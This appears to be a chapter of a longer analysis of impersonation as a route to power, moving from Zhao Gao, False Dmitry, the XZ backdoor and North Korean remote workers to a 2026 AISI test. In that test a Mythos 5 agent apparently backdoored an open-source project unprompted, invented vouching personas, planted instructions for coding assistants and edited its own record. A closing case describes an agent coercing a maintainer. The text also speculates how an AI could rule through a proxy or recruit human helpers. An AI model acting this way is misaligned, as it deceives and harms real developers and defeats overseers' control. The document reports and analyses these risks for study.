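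Examining the document would not have helped Fusu, because the seal was genuine and came from the official who normally used it. Meng Tian's advice to ask for confirmation might also have failed, because an ordinary request would have gone to the imperial carriage, where the forgers would have answered it. To check independently, Fusu's own messenger would have had to insist on seeing the emperor or ask somebody outside the plot who had recently seen him.

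But asking would still have caused a delay, and delay was dangerous to the conspirators, who had to hide a decaying body while the rightful heir was alive with an army. Meng Tian, who had received the same order with the same seal, gained some time by refusing to commit suicide. The messenger had him imprisoned, and he died later, when Huhai's government forced him to take poison. Fusu's duty to his father made even a question seem disobedient to him, a far stronger pressure than an employee feels when a chief executive asks for secrecy.

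### Governing through a real prince

With Fusu dead, the conspirators returned to the capital, announced the emperor's death and put Huhai on the throne. They no longer had to pretend that the First Emperor was giving orders. Huhai was the emperor's son and did hold the throne, so an official who went to check on him would have found the man he expected. But the claim that his father had chosen him was false, and hardly anyone alive could contradict it.

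In Sima Qian's account, Zhao Gao then told the new emperor, Huhai, that an emperor is exalted because his ministers hear his voice and never see his face. Huhai withdrew into the palace, and government business reached him through Zhao Gao. When Zhao Gao later accused Li Si of treason, he had more than ten of his own followers pose as imperial investigators. Each time Li Si told them he was innocent, they had him beaten. When the emperor sent a real investigator, Li Si took him for another impostor and confessed. The government executed Li Si in 208 BC.

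This is a crueller version of what Corona did to the pilots. When an honest listener finally came, Li Si did not tell him the truth, because his experience with the earlier impostors led him to expect another beating.

Zhao Gao's power over the court eventually went beyond deceiving it. In 207 BC he presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse, to find out which officials feared him enough to repeat something they knew was false. Some agreed with him, and he punished those who said it was a deer.

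Later that year Zhao Gao forced Huhai to kill himself. Sima Qian writes that Zhao Gao then put on the imperial seal, but the officials would not follow him, so he gave it to another member of the imperial family, Ziying. Ziying had him killed. Zhao Gao had controlled a prince for about three years, held the seal and was feared at court, yet he apparently could not take a prince's place. This supports the critic who says that standing matters, but it also shows that someone without standing can rule for years through a person who has it.

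An AI could in principle do the same. One convincing false order might remove a rival or appoint a cooperative official, and people would then obey that official because he really held the post. The AI would have to keep its influence over him, but it could stop impersonating people. Zhao Gao's access would probably be the hardest thing to reproduce. He kept the seal, carried the correspondence and had known the new emperor from childhood. An AI assistant that reads and sends a leader's messages would have some of the same advantages, but an outsider with a cloned voice would have very few.

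### A different account of the succession

The forged edict may never have existed. In 2009 Peking University acquired a collection of bamboo strips from the Western Han dynasty (202 BC to AD 9). One of the texts, *Zhao Zheng shu*, takes its title from a name for the First Emperor. In it, the dying ruler asks his ministers about the succession and agrees when Li Si and another senior official, Feng Quji, propose Huhai. Fusu still dies, but Huhai has him killed after lawfully taking the throne.

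The manuscript is old enough to be taken seriously as an alternative to Sima Qian's history, though it isn't obviously more reliable. Looters probably dug up the strips, so there is no record of the tomb they came from. The text contains speeches and moral lessons, and its author may have cared more about giving good advice than about recording what happened.

Historians have other reasons to doubt Sima Qian. He worked for the dynasty that replaced the Qin and had an interest in making Qin rule look illegitimate. He also recounts long private conversations between Zhao Gao and Li Si, and it is hard to see who could have reported them, since neither man had any reason to record how he had stolen the throne.

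In 2013, archaeologists found a wooden tablet in a well at Tuzishan, in Hunan province. It records a proclamation from the first year of Huhai's reign, in which he claims to be carrying out his father's last edict. The tablet doesn't settle whether the edict was real or forged, because he would have made this claim either way. It does suggest that the new government thought its subjects would care about the late emperor's choice.

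The story is therefore weak evidence that a single forged order once changed a dynasty, though its mechanism is more plausible than its details. A ruler who deals with the world through a few attendants gives them a chance to speak for him, and if they install a real heir, he keeps his position after the forged order has been carried out.

Sima Qian also records that when Chen Sheng and Wu Guang led a rebellion against Huhai in 209 BC, they falsely used Fusu's name to rally support. They reasoned that many people admired Fusu and did not know he was dead. The secrecy that had helped Huhai take the throne thus allowed his enemies to impersonate a popular prince.

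### The man who reigned as Dmitry

Dmitry, the youngest son of Ivan the Terrible, died at Uglich in 1591, aged eight. His half-brother Tsar Feodor died in 1598 without an heir, which ended the main line of the dynasty, and the nobleman Boris Godunov became tsar. A few years later, a pretender in Poland–Lithuania, a young man, claimed to be Dmitry. He said his mother had foreseen an attempt by Godunov to murder him, and that a doctor had hidden him in monasteries while the assassins killed another child.

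Historians call him False Dmitry I, and most believe that the real prince died at Uglich. Godunov's government said the claimant was a runaway monk, Grigory Otrepyev, but his origins remain uncertain. He could ride, read, and speak Russian and Polish, as people expected of a prince. Some who had known Ivan's family found his appearance convincing. Dmitry had last been seen as a small child, so few people could say with confidence that the claimant didn't look like him. The real Dmitry also could not disown him, as executives can when fraudsters impersonate them.

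His first supporters had good reasons not to examine his story closely. Polish nobles saw a chance to profit from Russia's troubles, and many reportedly backed him without believing him. He promised one of them, Jerzy Mniszech, rights over Pskov, Novgorod, Smolensk and another Russian town in exchange for marriage to Mniszech's daughter Marina. He converted to Catholicism in April 1604, which won him the help of the Jesuits and the pope's representative in Poland. King Sigismund gave him provisional support but promised no troops.

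In October 1604 he crossed into Russia with about 3,500 soldiers. Cossacks and others who hated Godunov joined him, and several southern towns accepted him as their ruler. He then lost a battle badly, and might have failed if Godunov had not suddenly died in April 1605. Godunov's sixteen-year-old son could not keep the boyars, the leading Russian nobles, loyal. They overthrew him on 1 June and backed Dmitry as tsar, and Dmitry's supporters soon had the boy and his mother killed.

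The boyars did not need to be certain that Dmitry was genuine to want him on the throne. He gave them a respectable reason to overthrow the Godunovs, since deserting a tsar for his rightful predecessor's son was not treason. In Weber's terms, he offered traditional legitimacy through descent. Once in power, he pardoned noble families whom Godunov had exiled, including the Romanovs. This gave them a direct interest in his being genuine, because otherwise their pardons came from an impostor.

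Maria Nagaya, the real Dmitry's mother, publicly accepted the pretender as her son. Godunov had made her a nun after her son's death, the new tsar restored her to honour, and she had obvious reasons to fear contradicting him. These motives made her word unreliable, although it seemed the best possible independent check because she had known the boy and her own identity was certain. An employee can expose a false lawyer on the telephone by calling the real one, but this kind of check fails if the real person has decided to lie.

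The boyar Vasily Shuisky supported three accounts of Prince Dmitry's fate, which shows how closely recognition of a claimant could follow political advantage. He had led the official inquiry at Uglich in 1591, so hardly anyone in Russia was better placed to know the truth. The inquiry found that the prince had accidentally stabbed himself. In 1605 Shuisky accepted the claimant as the living Dmitry. When he became tsar a year later, he said that Godunov had ordered the boy's murder.

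### Why he fell

The coalition weakened after it got rid of the Godunovs. The new tsar kept foreigners around him, let his Catholic and Protestant soldiers pray in Orthodox churches, and planned an alliance with Poland and a war against the Ottoman Empire. In May 1606 he married Marina, who did not convert to Orthodoxy as a tsar's bride normally would. Shuisky's followers spread a rumour that the tsar was about to have his Polish guards massacre the people of Moscow.

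On 17 May, about ten days after the wedding, boyars and a large crowd stormed the Kremlin. The tsar jumped from a window, broke his leg and hid in a bathhouse, where the boyars found him. They killed him quickly because they feared he would appeal to the crowd. They evidently thought ordinary Muscovites might still obey him, even though the courtiers who had accepted him had turned against him.

There is little sign that new evidence about False Dmitry's birth brought him down. Godunov's government had called him an impostor before he reached Moscow, and the accusation had not stopped him. It became dangerous when powerful people no longer gained from having accepted him in 1605. The boyars might also have killed a real prince who offended them, but they would have needed another justification. Shuisky, who belonged to a genuine branch of the old dynasty, lost the throne too, after four years.

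Dmitry's impersonation went well beyond the frauds, since he gave orders in public for eleven months to people who could see and question him. Some of his supporters probably believed his claim, but others obeyed because they wanted land, pardons or revenge. An AI using the identity of a dead or missing leader could perhaps attract a similar mix of believers and opportunists. It would then depend on the opportunists, who would know what it was and could expose it whenever they got a better offer.

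The people who killed Dmitry burned his body and fired the ashes from a cannon towards Poland. A second impostor appeared the next year, claiming to be Dmitry and to have survived. Marina, the first man's wife, recognised him as her husband. She had lived with the first man and could hardly have confused the two, but accepting the newcomer allowed her to remain tsarina in the eyes of his followers.

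## Invented people who earned trust: Jia Tan and North Korea's remote workers

An invented person has to earn trust, because there is no real tsar or chief executive whose standing they can borrow. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan earned trust by doing useful work on a free software project, and came close to gaining secret access to a vast number of computers.

North Korea has used a partly similar method to place programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies. These workers usually take a real person's name, but the employer has rarely heard of that person, so they too have to earn trust by working.

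### A small program that others rely on

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008. People came to use it widely, including for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system (Cox, 2024, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*).

Administrators of many Linux servers log in remotely through a program called OpenSSH. Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux had modified OpenSSH to load part of XZ, which it does not use directly. Anyone who could change XZ could therefore tamper with the program that controls who may log in.

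XZ is open source, so anyone can read its code and propose a change, called a patch, but only a maintainer can accept it. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Collin was the only maintainer for years and worked on the project in his own time, so other people's patches often had to wait. A stranger who offered competent help was welcome.

### Fourteen months of useful work

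Tan sent a first, harmless patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. More patches followed, and Cox finds nothing wrong with the early ones even in hindsight. In June 2022 Collin told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". In September Tan announced plans for the next release.

The Intercept (2024) says it is unclear exactly when Tan became co-maintainer. But on 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Tan added a batch of changes directly to the project, so Collin had given Tan permission by then. Collin published his last release in January 2023, and Tan published the next one in March.

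Other people had been pressing Collin to share control. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar complained that one of Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had accepted four others. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Kumar then wrote that Collin had lost interest, so nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. A day later Kumar asked Tan why he could not add the changes himself.

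Kumar and Ens were probably invented too. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. Securelist, which publishes research by the security company Kaspersky, treats Tan, Kumar and Ens as three identities in one campaign.

If so, this false corroboration was subtler than that on the Arup call, where fake colleagues seemed to confirm an order. Kumar and Ens made Collin believe that his users wanted a new maintainer when Tan was already helping. They said little about whether Tan was trustworthy.

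Cox concludes that the pressure worked, but it is hard to know how much it added. On 19 May, before the harshest messages arrived, Collin first wrote that Tan might get a bigger role, and he said Tan had already been helping him privately. Collin was an overworked volunteer and might well have promoted a useful contributor anyway, though perhaps later.

### The backdoor and the slow logins

In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor, a secret way into a computer, among the project's test files. The next day Tan published a release that contained it. On an affected machine, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

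Tan's position now helped spread the code to people Tan had never worked with. Debian added the release to its development version two days later. Tan also wrote to a Fedora developer to get it included there. When a testing tool reported errors caused by the backdoor, Tan published a false explanation and then a corrected release. In late March, a "Hans Jansen" asked Debian to adopt the corrected release. Jansen had contributed groundwork for the backdoor in 2023 and had no other online presence. Messages from several more unknown addresses supported the request, and Debian adopted the release within two days.

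Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins on machines running Debian's development version were using a lot of processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) gives an example of a refused login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected tampering with Debian's copy of XZ, then found that the backdoor came from the XZ project itself. He told Debian on 28 March and the public a day later, less than five weeks after the first release with the backdoor. Most of the affected systems were still pre-release versions. LWN wrote soon afterwards that the backdoor had apparently not been used against anyone, though it was too early to be certain.

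Freund had not investigated Tan's identity. He considered whether a hacker might have broken into Tan's computer, but thought it more likely that Tan was involved, because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. He therefore did not report the problem to the XZ project, where Tan might have read the report.

The kind of identity check that exposed the false executive at Arup would have achieved little here, because Collin would have truthfully confirmed to anyone who asked that Jia Tan was a maintainer. Tan was exposed because a flaw in the backdoor slowed logins enough for Freund to notice, and a better-written backdoor might not have done so.

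Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name Jia Tan. An LWN article on the backdoor calls it a probable alias for an unknown person or group. Neither Tan nor Collin replied to The Intercept. The patience and skill involved would suit an intelligence service, but they don't prove that one was responsible. Whoever used the name lost it and the trust they had built under it, but could start again under another name.

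### Getting a job with a stolen record

International and American sanctions restrict what North Korea can earn abroad, so the government sends skilled computer workers to take remote jobs under false identities. The Justice Department's 2024 indictment, *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, alleges that one group of these workers stole Americans' identities or paid people to lend them. The workers allegedly checked the details through online background-check services, wrote work histories to match particular job advertisements, and often applied through staffing companies.

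A stolen identity is useful because American employers have to confirm that a new employee may work in the country. Many use E-Verify, a government system that compares the employee's details with official records, and a real citizen's details match. E-Verify can't compare the photograph on a driving licence with the one held by the state that issued it, so a worker could put his own photograph on a licence in someone else's name.

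These workers are therefore partly impersonators, although the stolen name gives them no authority over the employer, unlike Messina's name at Fideuram. The name gives them a clean record, and they invent a career to go with it and then do the job. Lyngaas (2026), in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*, quotes the researcher Michael Barnhart as saying that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for such workers and claim to have checked their backgrounds. An employer may then treat the agency's word as independent confirmation, although the agency has accepted the same false documents.

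### Why the workers needed people in America

A company that hires a remote programmer usually sends a laptop. If a new employee who claimed to live in Arizona wanted it delivered to China, or always logged in from there, the company would ask questions. Wages also have to go into a bank account, and American banks won't knowingly deal with North Korea. The workers therefore needed somebody with an American address and bank account.

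In March 2020 someone approached Christina Chapman on LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of their company. She took in laptops for the workers at her homes, logged in to the employers' networks, sometimes daily, and let the workers control the machines from abroad, an arrangement called a laptop farm. She also received pay cheques, forged the signatures of the people named on them, sent the money overseas, and charged the workers a monthly fee.

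According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), Chapman's network used 68 stolen identities to defraud 309 American businesses and two international ones, and brought in over $17 million. Investigators took more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023, many with notes identifying the company and false employee each belonged to. She had sent another 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

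Gerut (2025) reports that Chapman claimed she did not know she was helping North Koreans. Prosecutors said she knew that the workers were abroad and were using other people's identities. Both could be true, because a helper can know that a business is dishonest without knowing who runs it. An AI would need similar helpers and could recruit them online without telling them it was an AI.

Besides storing computers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang set up companies with no employees or operations so that the workers would seem to belong to real American businesses, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. They and four other helpers received nearly $700,000. Like the launderers in the alleged $129 million fraud, they did the work that required real people whom banks would accept.

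### What AI added

The schemes began before deepfakes were easy to make, and AI has mainly made the false applicants more convincing. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* describes software that disguises an accent during an interview and an app that puts the worker's face into a stolen identity document. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) reports an FBI warning that workers have swapped their faces in video interviews. A joint warning from several governments, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), adds that language models can write convincing profiles and messages in a language the worker speaks badly.

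AI also helps give an invented person a past. The FBI told VOA that the workers had used generative AI and deepfakes to maintain false social media personas over long periods (*FBI “AI로 신분 위장·딥페이크 면접…북한 IT 요원은 국가 안보 중대 위협”*). An employer who looks up an applicant may find years of posts and take them as evidence that the person exists.

Even with better fakes, North Korea's remote workers still need other people's help. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) summarises an October 2026 FBI advisory, which says the workers now pay Americans to attend interviews and take drug tests for them because employers have become better at spotting false applicants. Some also hire freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the programming. A worker who can use AI to imitate a face on a screen still needs someone to take the drug test in person. Employers who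 insist on meeting applicants therefore force an impostor to find and pay a human accomplice, who may later talk to the police.

### How long the false employees lasted

Court records show that several of these operations ran for years:

| Case | Period | Companies | Money obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | October 2020 to October 2023 | 311 | Over $17 million |
| Kejia and Zhenxing Wang | About 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million |
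| Erick Prince and others | June 2020 to August 2024 | Over 64 | Over $943,000 |
| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 |
| Ohio indictment (alleged) | 2019 to 2025 | Over 70 | About $3 million |

These periods cover whole operations, and most individual jobs were probably much shorter. The Knoot case is the closest to a record of one false employee. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, companies sent laptops for "Andrew M." to Knoot's homes in Nashville for about 13 months, while a North Korean worked on them from China. The arrangement ended when the FBI searched Knoot's home.

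Andrew M. was a real person whose identity the conspirators had stolen, so he could have exposed the employee as an impostor. But he had no reason to contact companies he had never worked for, and they didn't suspect that the real Andrew M. was someone else. He was more likely to learn of the theft from the tax authorities, because employers report wages to the government. The Chapman scheme created false tax liabilities for more than 35 people.

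The records probably exaggerate how long such identities last, because criminal cases seldom include applicants who fail an interview or employees dismissed after a week. Chapman's associates tried three times to get into two government agencies, and stricter checks stopped them each time. But IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency* reports that in July 2026 the FBI discovered a North Korean worker at another agency. An FBI official called the case "a little bit baffling", and the bureau has not disclosed how long the person had worked there.

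There is good evidence that many of these workers do get hired. The law firm Baker McKenzie cites a US Treasury estimate that the schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that the security company CrowdStrike identified an average of two new cases a day in September 2026.

### Earned trust and borrowed rank

Jia Tan was an invented person, so nobody could expose the deception by calling the real Tan, as they could with an impersonated chief executive. This let Tan work in public for more than two years, and every good patch gave people another reason to trust him. The North Korean workers also gained trust through repeated contact as long as they did their jobs well, although a sudden request for a video call could still expose them.

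This kind of trust takes much longer to earn. The Arup fraudsters got about US$25.6 million from one employee in a week or two. Chapman's workers needed three years and more than 300 businesses to make $17 million, an average of about $55,000 per business, and much of it was pay for work they had actually done. They made less than the fraudsters, but they did not have to risk everything on one payment.

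The trust also brought only limited powers. Tan could publish new versions of XZ but could not tell Debian's developers what else to install, and Collin could take back what he had given. Tan had moved the project's website to pages Tan controlled, but Collin still owned the web address and returned the site to his own server after the discovery. A remote programmer usually has even less authority over other people, but his access can still be dangerous. Over about ten weeks in 2024, one of the workers the Wangs helped took files containing export-controlled military data from a Californian defence contractor.

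The objection that an AI is nobody is weaker in Tan's case than in that of the false executives, because Tan began as nobody and gained a real position from the person entitled to give it. In Cox's timeline, Tan deals with others only through emails and code, so the position did not require a face or a body. Developers then accepted Tan's releases largely because a maintainer had published them, which is close to what Barnard meant by the authority of a position.

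But they accepted releases of a compression program, and only while these seemed to serve the project. The North Korean workers did not rule anyone through their false identities either, and were themselves under orders. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports the Treasury's claim that Kim Ki Hyok leads a group of them in Russia, monitors them and makes sure they meet their earnings targets. North Korea used invented employees to deal with foreign companies, but it commanded the people behind them through ordinary state authority.

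An AI that could do the programming itself would not need to command such workers, and it could maintain many personas at once. Human organisers can already manage hundreds. The Justice Department says that a man named Didenko, who ran a website where people could rent or buy identities, managed as many as 871. Earning trust is slower because it depends on another person's judgement. Collin watched Tan's work for over a year before sharing control, and faster patches would not necessarily have made him decide sooner. In 2026, however, an AI agent tried something similar in a matter of hours.

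## An AI agent that invented people to vouch for it

In late July 2026, an AI agent using an invented identity offered a free software project a useful fix with harmful code hidden inside. When a bystander objected, the agent used a second invented identity to defend the first. The agent was running on Claude Mythos 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic supplies only to selected customers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the agent's hacking skills, but nobody there had told it to contact the project or pose as anyone.

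The approach resembled Jia Tan's, except that an AI agent chose the target, invented the people and wrote their messages. In the payment frauds, human criminals seem to have made those choices, so this incident is better evidence of what an AI might attempt by itself.

### The test and its conditions

In this kind of test, UK AISI puts an agent into a simulated company network and gives it a hacking task, such as finding a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared two of these networks across seven models and 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

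| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that the figures of 17 and 2 are counts, not rates, because AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent pursuing one plan, so they are not 19 independent examples of misbehaviour.

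AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour in the versions most customers use. It had not told the agents to leave outside websites alone or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models that already had safety training.

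In some runs, UK AISI also mistakenly gave agents on the harder network the prompt for the easier one, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). This led the agents to conclude, wrongly, that they could not solve the task without going outside its intended scope. An agent that thinks a task is otherwise impossible has more reason to try something extreme. But UK AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the right instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

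The deception was unprompted only in a limited sense. AISI had asked the agent to break into a network, and human hackers often do that by deceiving people. An agent that has learned how hackers work would have seen this tactic many times. Still, AISI did not suggest false names or human targets, and the people the agent approached had nothing to do with the exercise.

### A useful repair and a second opinion

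The agent searched the internet for words related to its task and found myNetwork, a free program for scanning networks. It mistakenly concluded that harmful code added to the program would eventually reach a machine inside the test. The Hacker News describes this reasoning as wrong at every step, but the agent was much more competent at approaching people.

The agent first researched the project and worked out when the maintainer was likely to be online. Then it proposed a change from an account named miraholt31. The change included a working fix, so a maintainer who tested it would have found that it did what the message promised. The fix gave the maintainer a reason to accept the rest of the change, much as real debts helped Rimasauskas collect money while posing as Quanta.

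The agent also wrote privately to the maintainer and another developer under invented names. According to The Hacker News, it sent them five file transfers. Two contained harmful code, and the other three were meant to persuade a person to accept the change.

Reuters (2026) identified the bystander who intervened as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. More than 20 of his internship applications had failed, and he was looking for software projects to help with to improve his record. He noticed the harmful code and posted a warning on the project's page.

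The agent replied as miraholt31 that the change did not download or run anything. "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany who used the program, then wrote from a second account that she had reviewed the code and found no malware. The agent, again as miraholt31, thanked her for "the independent verification", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's technical report on his blog.

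The agent planned this false corroboration. A summary of its reasoning, which Willison also reproduces, describes delaying Brandt's message a few minutes so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Like the false lawyers in the payment frauds, Brandt added no evidence, because the agent wrote both sets of messages.

The agent later changed its story and said the suspicious code was left over from private testing. This was hard to reconcile with its earlier denial and with Brandt's statement that she had found nothing wrong. The agent also edited the record of its work to hide the evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that while the agent publicly claimed to have corrected a mistake, it inserted a new version of the harmful code. The agent also considered starting again under another name.

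Demir told Reuters that the replies had made him "second-guess" whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked another copy of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him evaluate it. Both checks supported his original conclusion. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons". The agent had spent about 34 hours on the attempt.

### Invented people or copies of real ones

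Press accounts differ on where the false identities came from. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı* ("AI's deceptive abilities reached a new level in safety tests") that the agent created them by examining the profiles of real people. Reuters writes that the second account was "masquerading as" Lena Brandt, which could suggest that the agent copied a real engineer of that name.

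AISI's technical report supports a simpler account, that the agent made these people up. In the passages that Willison quotes, AISI describes the names on the emails as "fabricated personas" and the second account as posing as "another human user", and it doesn't identify any real person whom the agent copied. AISI does say that the agent researched real people, but they were the project's maintainers, whom it was trying to persuade. TRT Haber probably combined this research with the creation of the identities. The agent may have borrowed details from real profiles, but Brandt and miraholt31 were invented, so there was no real Lena Brandt to disown the review or lend it her reputation.

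### Passing as a person without gaining trust

Demir did not know he was arguing with software until AISI contacted him. He told Reuters he had assumed he had caught a skilled human hacker "because it was clearly lying to me". The agent passed as human but still failed to get its code accepted, which supports part of the critic's case. It failed because it had no standing in the project and its code could not pass inspection. Being a machine did not hold it back, since nobody involved seems to have known that it was one.

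Unlike Jia Tan, who began with harmless patches, the Mythos 5 agent put harmful code into its first contribution. A more patient agent might have submitted several genuine fixes first. This one was trying to finish a task in a test that lasted days, so its failure is weak evidence about what an AI could achieve in a year.

It is also hard to tell how close the agent came to succeeding. Demir's self-doubt suggests that even a reviewer with no reputation can have some effect when she appears to put a critic in the minority. If Demir had withdrawn his warning, the maintainer would have seen a working repair, a favourable review and no objections. UK AISI says that in several of the 19 cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. But Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is not known whether Brandt's review influenced them, or whether they would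 have found the harmful code without Demir.

The agent did get someone to run a harmful script, and briefly gained access to the environment in which it ran. But that person ran the script because they were suspicious, and had isolated it first, so the agent gained little.

The agent also tried to deceive other software. It hid instructions where AI coding assistants might read and follow them, and left a false automated message saying that a change had been approved. A person might ask who had approved it, but a coding assistant that treats the message as part of the project's records could proceed as if the approval were real. The agent didn't need to invent a persuasive person for this because it was imitating the project's routine notices.

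In another run, a Mythos 5 agent left its account details in public, with an invitation to other agents working on the same task. Later agents found the accounts and used them. An invented person can therefore outlast the agent that created it, and any trust that person has earned would pass to the next agent, though the agents in the test had not built a reputation to pass on. A human impostor can also hand over an account, but his successor has to learn how he wrote and what he told people. Copies of the same model would probably find it easier to continue in the same voice.

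### Whether the agent took its targets for real people

An agent that believes it is persuading a fictional character in a hacking exercise may not be willing to deceive real people. In August, AISI could not say whether this agent had believed the people it was persuading were real. In a passage of reasoning quoted by iTnews, the agent judged GitHub, the website that hosts myNetwork, to be "genuinely real". Yet it seems to have treated the developers it found there as part of the test.

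AISI published a second investigation on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces it as a study of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the agent submitted its harmful code, added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue from the edited version. A simulator supplied the responses, so nothing the model did could reach the internet. In separate trials, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and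 whether the attack was within the rules.

It took an average of about four added statements for Mythos 5 to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and against the rules. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every trial the researchers observed, even with 16 statements added. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

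That last result also suggests that AISI's missing instructions mattered. Explicitly forbidding the attack cut its frequency from every trial to about one in eight, whereas information about the target had not reduced it. The researchers put their rule in the agent's own summary of its work, and a rule from the people running the test might work better. But a rule that fails one time in eight would be poor protection against an agent that can try repeatedly.

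The model often justified continuing by claiming that its targets were simulated. In the original incident it had called them "personas". It argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in those of any other model they tested. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, whereas mere carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction.

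The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because the model seems to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue. In many other attacks, it did not discuss harm at all. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

The agent may therefore have had no single settled belief behind its behaviour. Mythos 5 could correctly answer a direct question about its target while acting as though the answer were different. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, writes that the model continued despite recognising that it could harm a real person. This makes its conduct sound more deliberate than the experiments can establish, because the model showed that recognition most clearly when researchers stopped the task and asked.

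Another difficulty with the experiments is that the maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so a model that said so was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend treating harmful behaviour in such tests as important evidence, because the July incident showed that a model can call real people simulated.

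Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. The result also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear conflict between their answers and their behaviour.

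In its own assessment, published the same day, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic also replayed the task from one point in the agent's record, and Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83 per cent of the replays. Kumari reports 0 to 13 per cent for three other models under similar conditions. The attack was therefore not a rare accident, at least once Mythos 5 had reached that point.

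These percentages measure how often a model attacked the project, not how often it invented people to support the attack. The evidence that AI agents adopt false identities without being told to comes mainly from one agent in the July incident, with some related activity in other runs. It shows that an agent can do this, but gives little idea of how often agents would in ordinary use.

The uncertainty about what the agent believed also matters less for the people it targeted. Demir and the maintainer were real even if the agent thought otherwise, so their responses are good evidence of how people treat an AI's invented personas. An agent that wrongly thinks its targets are fictional can harm them as much as one that knows they are real.

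### Pressure from an agent whose code was rejected

In another free software project, an AI agent published a personal attack on a human maintainer after he rejected its proposed change. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe the case, which became known as the MJ Rathbun incident, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. The project was matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and the agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI broad permissions to act for its user. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into reversing his decision.

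While the Mythos 5 agent had tried to persuade a maintainer that its code was safe, the matplotlib agent tried to make it unpleasant for a maintainer to keep saying no. It sought power through threats rather than authority, so it did not depend on a false identity. Readers can believe a damaging story about a maintainer without knowing or respecting its author.

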